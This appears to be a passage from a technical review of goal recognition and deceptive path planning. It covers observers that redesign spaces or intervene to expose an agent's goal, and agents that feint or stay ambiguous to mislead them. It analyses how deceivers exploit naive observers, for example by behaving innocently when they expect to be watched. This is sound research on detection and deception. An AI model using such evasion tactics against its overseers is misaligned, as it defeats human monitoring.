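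An agent that wants privacy can run the same calculations, because the path that reveals a weakness to the designer is also the best route for someone who wants to exploit it. Keren and colleagues describe their later work in which such agents, watched by noisy sensors, use the method to find the plan that keeps their goal ambiguous for longest. A building's owner can also redesign it to protect visitors' privacy. In the airport example, Pozanco and colleagues remove four moves so that every efficient passenger has to take four steps before revealing which gate they are heading for.

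### Moves that can go wrong

The methods described so far assume that agents' moves always take them where they intend to go. If a step up the middle sometimes lands a passenger one square to the right, a passenger seen on the right may not have chosen to go there. *New Metrics and Algorithms for Stochastic Goal Recognition Design Problems* (Wayllace, Hou and Yeoh, 2017) measures the expected number of moves an agent makes before its goal is clear.

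An earlier version of this measure compared goals two at a time, which can understate how long an agent stays hidden. In the paper's example, chance sends an agent to one of two places. From one place its moves can fit goal 1 or goal 2, and from the other they can fit goal 0 or goal 2. The agent can hide for two moves in either case, but no single pair of goals covers both cases, so the old measure gives 1.5. The new measure tracks which goals are still possible after each move and gives 2.

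On one small grid, where each move had a 10% chance of leaving the agent in place, blocking one action lowered the measure from 4.4 to 3.3, and blocking two lowered it to 2.2. Across 22 problems in five domains, blocking one action lowered the measure in only five problems, and blocking two lowered it in eight. It never fell in three of the domains, because each goal there had only one or two optimal policies, and blocking any action in them would have left no equally good way to reach the goal.

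Wayllace and colleagues also propose an average that weights goals by their prior probabilities. Blocking one action lowered this average in eight of the 22 problems, including some where the worst case stayed the same. The average is a sensible measure for ordinary visitors, but the worst case is a better measure for deceivers because they will look for the longest hidden path.

When the outcomes of moves are uncertain, an observer can also mistake a deliberate feint for an accident. The 2017 model doesn't cover such feints because its agents always choose optimal actions. *Stochastic Goal Recognition Design Problems with Suboptimal Agents* (Wayllace and Yeoh, 2022) allows a limited number of suboptimal actions.

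### Slowing down ambiguous routes

Some roads are too important to close. Xu and Yin (2019), in *Goal Identification Control Using an Information Entropy-Based Goal Uncertainty Metric*, let the observer add delays instead, as a police patrol might. To decide where, they work out how unsure a recogniser would be about the goal after seeing each possible move. They measure this with entropy, which is zero when one goal is certain and highest when all are equally likely:

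entropy = −Σ (probability of each goal × its logarithm)

From this they derive a score for each move, its relative goal uncertainty. At the airport entrance it is 0.32 for the step forward and 0 for a step to either side. (The formula printed in the paper averages over the other available moves, which would reverse this order, but the paper's description and example agree with the figures here.)

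The observer can delay only a limited number of roads. It chooses them to make the agent's route as costly as possible, with delays counting for more on ambiguous roads:

cost of a road = length + delay × (1 + relative goal uncertainty)

An agent that wants to hide its goal instead divides the weight of each road by (1 + relative goal uncertainty), so that ambiguous roads get lower weights and its route planner favors them. In a third version, the observer first places its delays, and the agent then picks a route that balances length against ambiguity.

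Xu and Yin tested these models on part of the Chicago road network, with 51 junctions and 113 roads. They recorded when the recogniser first gave the real goal a probability of at least 0.8, and compared the observer's design with an agent taking ambiguous routes. For one pair of goals, the design made this happen earlier by at least 40% of the route's length in 28 cases, but made no difference in more than 30. For another pair, it made no difference in 47 of 60 cases. When both sides planned, the average gain in the ambiguous cases was between 2% and 20% of the route, depending on the goals.

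The agent in the third version responds to the delays and tries to conceal its goal, which makes it one of the few real opponents in this literature. But the observer computes its uncertainty scores in advance, with equal priors and a fixed model of how agents move. It doesn't account for a hiding agent's preference for ambiguous roads, as an observer in equilibrium would.

### Designs based on how people actually move

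People don't always take shortest paths, and the ways they deviate are more complex than adding a few extra steps. In *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents*, Kasumba, Yu and colleagues (2024) accept any model of behaviour, including one learned from data. They generate 150,000 random grids, calculate the worst-case distinctiveness of each for the modelled agent, and train a neural network to predict it. An optimiser then uses the network to find the square whose change should help most, changes it, and repeats.

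On 6-by-6 grids with efficient agents, the new method lowered the measure about as much as an exhaustive search did, in 0.2 seconds instead of 2. On 13-by-13 grids, the exhaustive search and the 2014 method could not finish a single grid within an hour. The new method could, and it reduced the measure more than either of two simpler searches did, both of which picked the best single change each time.

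Kasumba and colleagues trained a network to predict people's moves, using data from 200 people who each played 15 navigation games. The network predicted 84% of the moves in the test data, compared with 71% for a model that assumes people take the shortest path. They then redesigned 30 grids, with up to 20 changes each, and recruited people to navigate them. In the grids designed with the network, people with different goals shared the fewest moves, and a Bayesian recogniser identified their goals most accurately from partial paths.

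These players were not trying to hide anything, and could hardly have done so, because the screen showed each player's other candidate goal as a blocked square. Kasumba and colleagues acknowledge that they assume behaviour stays the same. A deceiver could break that assumption by changing how it moves, as it could with recognisers trained on an agent's habits.

### The burden on honest agents

Redesign affects everyone who uses the space, and most of them have nothing to hide. The main safeguard is the rule that no goal may become harder to reach, but it covers only journeys from the chosen starting point to the listed goals. In the airport, the full wall keeps both gates six steps from the entrance, but a passenger who goes to the wrong gate now needs 12 steps to reach the other one instead of four. Passengers who make no mistake also lose most of their possible routes, which matters if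 the remaining routes get crowded.

The rule also limits what the designer can achieve, as the domains with only one or two optimal policies show. Keren and colleagues suggest that a designer could instead cap the increase in cost. Xu and Yin drop the rule because they consider the observer's own resources the more relevant limit in a conflict. That is reasonable on a battlefield, but less so in an airport, where ordinary travellers would bear almost all of the added cost. Counting steps also misses the loss of privacy, since a layout that exposes a deceiver's destination exposes everyone else's too. Kasumba and colleagues warn that better models of human behaviour could serve unethical surveillance.

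### Agents that respond to the redesign

An observer can make agents easier to tell apart by offering rewards as well as by adding walls. In *Active Inference via Incentive Design*, Wei, Shi and colleagues (2025) study an observer that offers payments for certain actions in certain places. The offer is public and the same for everyone, but agents with different aims or abilities respond to it differently. The observer chooses payments to minimize its uncertainty about an agent's type plus a penalty for the cost of the payments.

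The experiment used a 10-by-10 grid with 12 imperfect sensors and five equally likely types of agent, which differed in their goals and how reliably they moved. Three of the types produced almost the same sensor readings. Without payments, the observer identified the right type 28.7% of the time, not much better than the 20% expected from guessing. With payments, it was right 57.1% of the time.

Unlike the efficient passengers in the airport, these agents adjust fully to the new rewards. But they treat the payments as ordinary rewards and don't consider what their response reveals. The attacker in the security game with blocked edges does replan its concealment for the altered map. Similarly, an agent that recognised Wei and colleagues' payments as a test could turn down the ones meant for its own type and imitate another type. The payments would then expose it only if they were worth more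 to it than staying hidden. *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (2025) also describes work by Gall, Ruml and Keren in which the observer changes the setting while the agent is moving.

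## Observers that act to expose a hidden goal

An observer who could not redesign a building beforehand can still act once someone is inside. A guard can walk to a better viewpoint, close a door to see which way the person turns, or wait at a spot within reach of several exits. Each action takes time, and some show the person that the guard is watching.

### Deciding when to look

Most observers also have other work to do. In *Active Goal Recognition*, Amato and Baisero (2019) study how an observer should divide its time between that work and watching an agent. In one of their examples, the agent walks along a corridor with 21 doors, stops at the one it wants and waits for the observer to open it by remote control. On each step the observer can work, look at the agent or open a door. Working earns a reward of 10, and looking loses 2. Opening the right door once the agent is there earns 100,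 and any other attempt to open a door loses 100. A look therefore leaves the observer 12 worse off than a step of work.

They model this as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard way to plan when some relevant facts are hidden. The observer keeps a probability for every combination of the agent's position and goal, and chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward. It gets no reward for information itself, so looking is worthwhile only if it is likely to improve a later decision.

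The observer's best policy is to work for the first few steps, when seeing the agent would reveal little about its door, and then look. If the agent is waiting, the observer opens the door. Otherwise, the observer goes back to work and checks again later. In a second example, the agent and observer share a room with walls. The agent visits several task stations and needs help at the last one, and the observer sees the agent only when nothing blocks the view. The table gives average total rewards.

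| Observer | Corridor | Shared room |
|---|---|---|
| Works and ignores the agent | 157.1 | 72.5 |
| Helps the agent and never works | 68.1 | 53.3 |
| Balances the two | 205.3 | 102.8 |
| Balances the two and always sees the agent for free | 223.1 | 104.6 |

Free observations would raise the reward by only 9% in the corridor and 2% in the room, so a few well-timed observations are nearly as good as constant observation. Both test problems are small, though, and the solver failed on versions with more than about 6,000 states.

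The agents in these examples want help and have no reason to mislead the observer. A deceiver that knew the observer's schedule could behave innocently whenever it expected to be observed. Harbour police randomise their patrols to prevent this, but randomising has no benefit in a planning model that assumes the agent never reacts.

### Choosing tests that separate the goals

An observer also has to decide where to look. Shvo and McIlraith (2020), in a paper also called *Active Goal Recognition*, base this decision on landmarks, which are facts that must become true at some point in every plan for a goal. Their example is a fugitive who may leave a city by plane, train or bus. The police have a drone but can set up only one roadblock. Every route to the airport passes the library, but the best routes to the two stations don't, so the police send the drone to the library.

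The observer first lists the landmarks for each candidate goal and picks those shared by the fewest goals. A planner then works out how the observer can check one of these landmarks. The observer carries out the check and gives the result to an ordinary goal recogniser.

Shvo and McIlraith compared this observer with a passive one on 15 problems in each of seven domains. They measured how much of the agent's plan remained when the recogniser settled on the right goal. The averages ranged from 38% to 85% for the passive observer and from 52% to 90% for the active one. The smallest gain was 5.5 percentage points, in the fugitive domain, and the largest was 21.8. In a grid domain with locked doors, after 20% of the agent's actions, the active observer had yet to rule out 10% of the wrong goals, compared with 80% for the passive one. The experiments probably overstate these gains, because they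 ignored the time the observer would need to carry out its checks.

In another test, they let the observer take actions such as changing locks, stealing keys or shutting down servers. The planner then eliminated goals by making them impossible to achieve. This shortened the list of goals only by interfering with the agent, so they removed every action that could affect a landmark.

All the agents in these experiments followed optimal plans, and the method depends on this because it drops a goal if no optimal plan for that goal fits the result of a check. A fugitive bound for the bus station could walk past the library first, and the police would then rule out the bus station and put their only roadblock on the way to the airport.

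Shvo and McIlraith also define a stricter test, refutation, which drops a goal only if no plan for it, however wasteful, fits the observations. A deceiver therefore can't use a feint to remove its real goal from the list. A fugitive who really is flying also can't avoid the airport's landmarks. But refutation is slower, because a fugitive who passes the library can still turn back to the bus station, and the police can't rule out the bus station until turning back becomes impossible.

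### Treating silence as evidence

*Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* considers an observer whose only task is to identify the goal. In its first example, the observer can place one monitor on a map with two goals, green and purple. A cell on the best routes to both goals is a poor choice, even though the agent will probably cross it. A cell on the way to green alone is better, because the observer learns something whether or not the monitor goes off.

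Suppose the goals are equally likely, and 80% of agents bound for green cross the monitored cell, compared with 10% of those bound for purple. If the monitor goes off, the probability of green rises to 0.4/0.45 ≈ 0.89. If it does not, the probability of green falls to 0.1/0.55 ≈ 0.18.

A moving observer has to do this repeatedly, and often doesn't know where the agent is. It therefore keeps a joint probability for every combination of the agent's position and goal, and updates these in two stages. The first predicts how the agent has moved:

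predicted probability of a position and goal = Σ over previous positions (previous joint probability × probability of moving to the new position, given the goal)

The second takes account of what the observer saw, including nothing:

new joint probability ∝ predicted probability × probability of that observation if the agent is at that position

The observer rescales the results to sum to one. Adding them up over all positions gives the probability of each goal.

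The observer wants its next move to maximise the probability it will assign to the real goal. Because it doesn't know which goal is real, it averages over its own beliefs, which gives the score Σ (probability of each goal)². With two equally likely goals, the score is 0.5. Observing whether the monitor on the way to green reports anything raises the expected score to about 0.75. A monitor that every agent crosses would leave it at 0.5.

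Calculating the best sequence of moves exactly would take too long, so the observer uses Monte Carlo tree search. Before each move, it runs 100 simulations. In each simulation, it tries some moves, samples a goal and position from its current beliefs, works out what it would see, and scores the updated beliefs. The version in the experiments also rewarded narrowing down the agent's location.

The experiments used grids of 10 by 10 and 20 by 20 cells, with three candidate goals. The observer could see a 5-by-5 area in front of it, except where obstacles blocked its view. The agent took the best route according to a private map of costs, so its path could look inefficient. The table gives the share of trials in which the observer assigned the real goal a probability above 0.5 at the end. Each combination of grid size and starting distance had 50 trials.

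| Observer | Small grid, 3 cells apart | Small grid, 7 cells apart | Large grid, 3 cells apart | Large grid, 10 cells apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves at random, cost-based recogniser | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| Finds and follows the agent, cost-based recogniser | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.16 |
| Heads for the agent's likeliest position, joint probabilities | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Tree search, joint probabilities | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.30 |

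Most of the improvement came from the joint probabilities. When both recognisers received the same observations, the one with joint probabilities did better in every setting, because the cost-based one ignored steps on which the observer saw nothing. Tree search did no better overall than heading for the agent's most likely position. Its lead in the third column is only three trials, and it did much worse in the fourth. On large grids it looked ahead four steps on average, which may have been too few to reach a point where the observer would see the agent.

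The observer learns from the absence of an alarm because it assumes the agent doesn't know where the observer is looking. If agents bound for green know about the monitor and always go round it, the observer will still give purple a probability of 0.82 when no alarm sounds, but the correct figure is 0.9/1.9 ≈ 0.47. An alarm would then mean the agent is certainly bound for purple, but the observer would conclude that green is the more likely goal. The paper gives a high-altitude drone as a case where the assumption is reasonable, and leaves agents that know about the observer to future work.

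### Blocking routes while the agent moves

Seeing an agent more clearly doesn't reveal its goal if its route suits two goals equally well. Gall, Ruml and Keren (2021), in *Active Goal Recognition Design*, therefore let the observer change the environment while the agent is acting. Their example is a toddler running across a playground towards both a sand pit and a dangerously tall slide. If her caregiver steps into the middle of the path, she has to go left or right, which shows which one she is heading for.

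The paper describes earlier work in which an observer provokes opponents into revealing their intentions by how they react. The paper's own observer can plan a longer series of interventions. It takes turns with the agent, and on a grid it can block a cell next to the agent, provided that no goal becomes harder to reach.

The observer has to consider whether it can reach a cell in time. In one example, the most useful cell to block is directly in front of the agent, but the agent will pass it before the observer arrives, so the observer does better to block a cell further along.

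It also matters how long the observer has left to respond. Suppose goal A is three steps away and goal C is four. For each goal, half the agents reveal their destination after one step and the other half after three. The observer can block the late-revealing route to either A or C. Both blocks reduce the average number of ambiguous steps equally, but a late-revealing agent bound for A has already arrived when its goal becomes clear, while one bound for C still has a step to go. Gall and colleagues therefore measure the fraction of the journey an agent has completed when its goal becomes clear. Blocking the route to A lowers the average fraction for that goal from 2/3 to 1/3, and blocking the route to C lowers it from 1/2 to 1/4, so the observer should block the route to A first.

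The observer chooses an intervention by searching a tree of possible futures. At its own turns it takes the option with the lowest expected fraction. At the agent's turns it averages over the possible moves, assuming the agent is equally likely to follow any optimal route to its goal. The search always finds the best intervention under these assumptions, but its running time grows exponentially with the depth of the tree, and the reported tests went no deeper than five.

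Gall and colleagues place their model between passive recognition and two-player games, because the agent adapts to paths that are already blocked but doesn't anticipate new blocks or try to hide its goal. This matters in the street grid, where only one of the 252 shortest routes to B goes five blocks north before turning. A deceiver would take that route, but the observer gives it a probability of 1 in 252 and expects less than one ambiguous step on average, so it has little reason to block the way north.

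A deceiver willing to walk two extra blocks can do even better. If an agent bound for B begins with one step west, its path can no longer be an optimal route to B. The observer therefore rules out B, concludes that the goal is A and stops intervening.

The observer would be protected from the first trick if it assumed the worst case at the agent's turns instead of averaging. This wouldn't help against the second trick unless the observer also allowed for wasteful routes, which would make the tree much larger.

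### Getting into position before the goal is clear

Sometimes the observer needs to stop the agent as well as recognise its goal. In earlier counterplanning methods, the observer first inferred the goal and then looked for a landmark it could block in time, but by then it was often too late. In *Anticipatory Counterplanning* (Pozanco, E-Martín and colleagues, 2022), the observer starts moving at once towards a position from which it could respond to several goals.

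They illustrate this with a police patrol and a fugitive who may be heading for an airport, a train station or a bus station. The observer lists the landmarks it could still block for each goal and weights each by how often it appears. The list has nine entries. Three cells in the middle of the map appear twice, because they block the way to both the bus and train stations, so each gets a weight of 2/9. The three destinations get 1/9 each. The patrol moves towards the centroid, the position with the lowest weighted average distance to these landmarks.

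The patrol therefore takes one step towards the middle while the fugitive steps north. The bus and the train are now the most likely goals, and the patrol can reach a cell that blocks both. If it had stood still during the first step, it would have been too late to reach that cell in time.

Pozanco and colleagues compared four observers on 100 random tasks in each of four domains. The table gives the share of tasks in which each observer stopped its opponent.

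| What the observer does until it finds a way to block the opponent | Police and fugitive | Painting blocks so that a rival can't build words | Stealing samples from a rover | Competing to hire graduates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Moves at random | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Heads for a randomly chosen goal | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Heads for the centroid | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

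Heading for the centroid was at least as good as the alternatives in every domain, but it isn't always the right choice. If the fugitive had been going to the airport, the patrol would have moved away from the one place it needed to block. The calculations also take 40 to 60 seconds per step on average, which is slow for a live pursuit.

Blocking a landmark that several goals share helps against deceivers, because it stops an opponent bound for any of those goals and the observer doesn't need to know which is real. But the algorithm looks for landmarks shared by the goals that currently seem most likely, and a deceiver can influence which goals those are. A fugitive bound for the airport could also begin by stepping north. The patrol would then block the way to the two stations and leave the airport unguarded, and the algorithm stops observing once it has found such a plan. Pozanco and colleagues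 assume that the opponent's goal and plan never change, and leave deceptive opponents to future work.

### A deceiver that expects the observer to intervene

These observers are active, but the agents they watch don't react to being tested. Even the follower that Hu and colleagues model, which tries to hide its intent, doesn't know that it is being tested. Many recognisers make even stronger assumptions. *WoRD* (2026), a recogniser for agents seen only through noisy measurements, assumes that the agent ignores the observer and that the observer does nothing to influence the agent.

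The assumption is more realistic if the observer hides its tests, and Shvo and McIlraith suggest constraining the observer's plan so that the agent cannot see them. A fugitive who saw a drone hovering over the library would learn which goal the police were checking and where a feint would be most effective.

Suttle, Milzman and colleagues (2025), in *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions*, study the problem from the deceiver's side. Their agent knows that the observer can place one obstacle at any of several points. The observer calculates how difficult each obstacle would make the journey to each goal, then chooses the obstacle with the highest expected difficulty under its current beliefs.

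The deceiver can plan its path to minimise the cost that the observer expects its best obstacle to impose, which leads to a form of ambiguity. Alternatively, it can minimise the actual cost to itself of the obstacle that the observer would choose, which leads to a form of exaggeration.

For example, suppose a first obstacle adds four steps to a journey to A and none to a journey to B, and a second adds two steps to a journey to B and none to A. If the observer assigns A probability p, it expects the first obstacle to add 4p steps and the second to add 2(1 − p), so it chooses the first whenever p is above 1/3. A deceiver that minimises the observer's expected gain therefore aims for p = 1/3, where both obstacles look equally good, rather than 1/2. A deceiver bound for B that minimises its own steps needs only to keep p above 1/3. Raising p to 0.965, as the feint in the street grid does, would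 save it no further steps.

Suttle and colleagues find the deceiver's path with linear programming, and a parameter controls how long a detour the deceiver will accept. On two grids, they compared this method with planners designed for passive observers and with a cautious planner that prepares for the worst intervention. Each agent followed its planned path until the observer placed an obstacle, then took the shortest remaining route to its goal.

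The new planner did best when the obstacle came during the "critical deception window", when the observer's beliefs depend strongly on where the agent is and the obstacle greatly affects the agent's journey. This window ran from step 1 to step 5 on the first grid and from step 19 to step 30 on the second. Within it, the new planner usually produced shorter journeys than the planners for passive observers, and did as well as or better than the cautious one. But on the second grid, an older planner that aims for ambiguity overtook it after step 26. Outside the window the results were mixed, and on the first grid the older planners did better.

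The older planners also wasted steps near decoys that did not affect where the observer would place its obstacle. The new planner ignored such decoys.

The observer in this model chooses its obstacle in its own interest, but Suttle and colleagues acknowledge that it is naive. They present the model as a compromise that is easier to compute than an equilibrium between the two sides.

In the example with two obstacles, an agent bound for A wants the observer to block the way to B. On the street grid, with equal priors, one step east brings p below 1/3. The agent then reaches A in 12 steps, whereas an honest agent would need 14 because the observer would block its way. If the observer knew that every agent first steps east, whatever its goal, it would learn nothing from that step. It would leave p at 1/2 and block the way to A, and the agent would need 16 steps.

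## Does deception built for a naive observer work on a strategic one?

Most deceptive planners are designed to fool a naive observer. A strategic observer would expect feints and give them less weight, so the paths these planners produce might not fool it.

### What a feint is worth when the observer expects it

Suppose goals A and B on the street grid are equally likely. Agents bound for A always begin by walking two blocks west. Agents bound for B do the same with probability q, as a feint, and otherwise walk two blocks east. After seeing an agent walk west, an observer that knows q should have this belief:

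belief in A = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5q) = 1 / (1 + q)

A naive observer gives A a probability of 0.965 whatever q is. That figure would be right if only about one in 28 agents bound for B feinted.

| Share of B-bound agents that feint (q) | Share of all agents that walk west | Correct belief in A after a walk west | Correct belief in A, averaged over all agents | Naive belief in A, averaged over all agents |
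|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.616 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.667 | 0.5 | 0.733 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.965 |

The fourth column is always 0.5 because a correct observer's average belief in A equals its prior. This average is a sum over all possible observations, where each term is the probability of the observation times the belief in A that it justifies. By Bayes' rule, each term is the probability that the observer makes that observation and the goal is A, so the terms add up to the probability that the goal is A, which is the prior.

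The resource allocation game of Pan and colleagues follows the same rule. The defender strengthens asset 0 first only 27% of the time, and this raises the attacker's belief that the asset is real to 0.53. The other 73% of the time, the belief falls to 0.08. The weighted average of the two beliefs is the prior, 0.2.

A deceiver can therefore make a correct observer less certain, but it can't shift the observer's average belief towards a decoy. It also can't push the average belief in its real goal below the prior. On the street grid, a B-bound agent that feints leaves the observer with a belief in B of q/(1 + q), and one that walks east reveals its goal. The average over B-bound agents is 1/(1 + q), which is never less than 0.5. The observer can still be misled in a particular encounter. If half the B-bound agents feint (q = 0.5), each feint lowers the observer's belief in B to one third.

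This protection depends on the observer knowing q. If every B-bound agent feinted but the observer expected only one in ten to, it would be 91% sure of A every time. In an equilibrium, the observer can work out q from the deceiver's interests. Otherwise it has to estimate q, perhaps from past encounters.

An observer that knows q may still act the same way as a naive one. If q is one half and each defender always guards the likelier goal, both guard A after a walk west, although the naive defender's belief in A is 0.965 and the strategic defender's is 0.667. Overall, each would be right 75% of the time. They would act differently if each had only one guard and moved it only when at least 90% sure, because the naive defender would move and the strategic one would wait.

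### One feint against three defenders

The two-goal path game shows how much worse a feint can do against a better observer. At each step on the street grid, the defender gets one unit of resources to assign, and the attacker wants as few units as possible assigned to its real goal. The prior probabilities are 0.6 for goal A and 0.4 for goal B.

The naive defender uses the model that Rostobaya and colleagues took from Dragan and colleagues for their 2025 comparison. The length of the path so far affects both goals equally and cancels out, which leaves:

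belief in a goal ∝ prior × e^(distance from the start to the goal − distance still to go)

After each step, this defender assigns the resources to the goal it considers more likely. On the street grid, it assigns them to A while the attacker is in the middle column or west of it, and to B otherwise. The table compares this defender with the equilibrium defender, which responds to new progress towards A by assigning resources there, and with a defender that knows the attackers' plan and applies Bayes' rule.

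| Attackers' plan | Naive defender | Equilibrium defender | Defender that knows the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five blocks towards the real goal's side, then five north | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Five blocks north, then five towards the real goal | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Two blocks towards the wrong side, five north, then seven back | 5.6 | 8.8 | 14 |

The figures are average amounts at the real goal. Compared with revealing the goal at once, the feint saves the attackers 4.4 units against the naive defender but only 1.2 against the equilibrium defender, a drop of nearly three quarters. The ambiguous plan in the second row saves 2 units against each of the three defenders.

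Always feinting can hurt the attacker, as the last figure in the table shows. If the defender knows that every attacker starts in the wrong direction, it can identify the goal from the first step. It then gets 14 units, more than it would against honest attackers, because the feint makes the journey longer.

The equilibrium defender doesn't exploit predictable feints in this way, because its rule doesn't account for the attackers' plan. The equilibrium attacker in Pan and colleagues' game likewise does little to exploit a weak defender. Even a defender that assigns resources at random averages −16.85 against it, close to the equilibrium payoff of −16.68.

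A stricter test of a deceptive plan is to calculate the observer's best reply to it. Rostobaya and colleagues' 2026 method does this repeatedly for games in which both sides have secrets. It starts with a few strategies for each player and solves the game using only those. It then finds each player's best reply from the full range of strategies, adds these replies and solves the game again. It stops when neither player could gain more than a small preset amount by switching. On the street grid, this search could begin with the naive defender, find the feint as a best reply to it, and then find the defender that reads the feint in reverse.

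### Older deceptive paths against the equilibrium defender

Rostobaya and colleagues (2025) made the most direct published comparison. They generated exaggerated and ambiguous paths with Dragan and colleagues' method, which considers only the naive observer's beliefs and ignores the resources the defender will assign. They then ran these paths against the equilibrium defender.

The first test used one 10-by-10 grid with obstacles and prior probabilities of 0.6 for goal A and 0.4 for goal B. When the attacker was heading for B, both older paths did worse than the equilibrium path. When the attacker was heading for A, the choice of path made no difference, because every route to A that avoids B does equally well on average against this defender.

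The second test used the random 20-by-20 grids from the earlier value-of-information calculation, with the same priors and up to 40% of the cells blocked. Every map had at least one path to each goal that didn't pass through the other goal. Ambiguity did better than exaggeration, but both again did worse than the equilibrium paths. As in the first test, the differences came entirely from attackers bound for B.

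An equilibrium path is by definition a best reply to the equilibrium defender, so the older paths could not have done better than the equilibrium paths. The ranking of the two older strategies is more useful, and it can be explained on the street grid. If an attacker bound for B goes one block further west, it has to walk an extra block back. The defender assigns resources to A on the outward step and to B on the return step, so the feint adds one unit at the real goal. Walking north instead brings the attacker closer to B while the defender's resources go to A.

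Rostobaya and colleagues did not test the older paths against the naive defender they were designed for. Their experiments therefore show that these paths are not the best choice against a strategic defender, but not how much less effective they are than against a naive one. The street grid calculation gives figures for both defenders on one simple map, and the loss could be larger or smaller on others. The experiments also cover only two goals and one kind of payoff. The strategies might rank differently if, for example, the defender had to move a single guard.

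### How a naive defender can seem almost as good

Rostobaya and colleagues also tested the naive defender against the equilibrium attacker. On the 10-by-10 grid it got an average of 11 units at the real goal, only slightly fewer than the equilibrium defender's 11.4. The averages conceal large differences between attackers:

| Attacker | Probability | Equilibrium defender | Naive defender |
|---|---|---|---|
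| Bound for A, leaves the shared path early | 0.2 | 15 | 15 |
| Bound for A, stays on the shared path longer | 0.4 | 15 | 5 |
| Bound for B | 0.4 | 6 | 15 |
| Average | | 11.4 | 11 |

The naive defender takes much of the shared path as a sign that the attacker is heading for B, so it defends B much better than the equilibrium defender does and A much worse. These differences nearly cancel out because the equilibrium attacker makes the two goals equally likely on the middle part of the shared path, so every assignment there does equally well on average. The naive defender loses only through its mistakes elsewhere.

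On the 20-by-20 grids without obstacles, the naive defender did exactly as well as the equilibrium defender, because both made the same assignments along the equilibrium paths. The same is true in the second row for the street grid, where both get 8.

Naivety can still hurt the defender. An equilibrium attacker protects itself against a strategic defender and doesn't try to exploit a naive one. If attackers on the 10-by-10 grid knew that the defender was naive, those bound for A could always stay on the shared path longer and face 5 units instead of an average of 8.33. That change alone would lower the defender's average from 11 to 9. An equilibrium defender averages at least 11.4 whatever the attackers do.

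The same distinction applies on the street grid. The naive defender gets 8 against equilibrium attackers but 5.6 against attackers that feint, and no other attack plan could reduce its average further. A defender should therefore judge a recogniser by how it performs both against attackers that know its method and against attackers that expect a stronger opponent.

### Deception that a strategic observer cannot prevent

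A strategic observer reduces the gain from deception but doesn't always remove it. On the street grid, a defender that knows the attackers' ambiguous plan has an average of 8 units at the real goal, compared with 10 if it knew the goal. In Pan and colleagues' game, hiding the real asset improves the defender's result by 19% against an attacker that reasons correctly.

These gains are consistent with the rule about average beliefs. The deceiver benefits because the observer has to act before it knows enough, and an unbiased belief can still lead to the wrong choice. Shishika and colleagues' turret has the same difficulty. It can choose any policy, but from some starting positions fast attackers can hide their speed until it has to guess.

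Ambiguity therefore still works on a strategic observer, although exaggeration works better on a naive one. Exaggeration relies on the observer drawing the wrong conclusion from a detour. Ambiguity only needs part of the route to suit both goals, and knowing the strategy doesn't help the observer tell the goals apart there.

### People who know that they may be deceived

Liu and colleagues tested whether a warning protects people from deception. They designed two kinds of agent that try to hide which of several destinations they are heading for. The ambiguity agent chooses moves that leave an observer as uncertain as possible while making progress towards the real destination, and it stops considering decoys that no longer look plausible. The irrationality agent balances efficient progress against behaviour that makes little sense for any destination.

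They first tested the agents on a naive recogniser. At each step, they subtracted the probability it gave the real destination from the probability it gave the most likely decoy, then averaged the differences. A higher score means more deception, and a score above zero means that, on average, the recogniser gave a decoy a higher probability than the real destination.

| Agent | Average score against the naive recogniser |
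|---|---|
| Honest | −0.24 |
| Ambiguity | −0.16 |
| Irrationality, lower setting | −0.13 |
| Irrationality, higher setting | −0.009 |

All the deceptive agents hid their destinations better than the honest agent did, although on average the recogniser still gave the real destination a higher probability than any decoy. The irrationality agent's advantage came with much longer paths, and at the higher setting some were more than four times as long as the honest path.

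Liu and colleagues then recruited 69 people and told them that an agent might try to hide its destination. Each person judged 38 partial paths, drawn at random from a set that covered 40 maps and showed the first 25%, 50% or 75% of the journey. At 25%, people's accuracy was close to chance. At 75%, the deceptive agents still misled people on average, whereas the naive recogniser ranked the real destination first by that point. Deception worked better on maps with five possible destinations than on maps with three.

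The warning also led people to misjudge honest agents. Early in the journey, people on average gave some decoy a higher probability than the honest agent's real destination, which the naive recogniser never did. Liu and colleagues suggest that people expected the agent to show them a false goal. Even a perfect observer must lose some confidence in honest agents when others deceive. If every B-bound agent on the street grid feints, an honest agent walking west towards A can raise the observer's belief in A to at most 0.5.

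The experiment can't show whether awareness makes people worse at recognising goals, because it had no unwarned group with which to separate the effect of suspicion from the difficulty of the task. The warned participants were less accurate than the recogniser even on honest paths, but a computer can compare route lengths exactly. Participants also had little incentive to do well, since they received US$4 regardless of accuracy. And they knew much less than the equilibrium observer, because they had been warned only that an agent might deceive them, not how often or in what way.

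People who meet the same deceiver repeatedly have more evidence about how it behaves. In Dragan and colleagues' study with repeated rounds, exaggeration misled more people at first, but by the last round ambiguity misled significantly more. The two strategies rank the same way against the equilibrium defender. A deceiver can also vary its approach. In *Using Markov Decision Process to Model Deception* (2019), an adaptive algorithm for a simulated robot kept deceiving people over several encounters, and did so more effectively than choosing deceptive strategies at random.

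## Does learning from past encounters protect the observer?

An observer without a game model has to learn from experience how often deceivers feint. On the street grid, it must estimate q, the share of B-bound agents that start by walking west, as every A-bound agent does.

Suppose every B-bound agent feints, but the observer initially expects only one in ten to, and gives this expectation as much weight as ten past cases. After ten feints, its estimate of q is (1 + 10)/20 = 0.55, and after ninety it is (1 + 90)/100 = 0.91. The probability it assigns to A after seeing an agent walk west falls from 0.91 initially to 0.65 after ten feints and 0.52 after ninety, close to the correct 0.5. Learning works here because the agents keep using the same trick and the observer finds out each agent's destination.

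### Retraining a recogniser after every encounter

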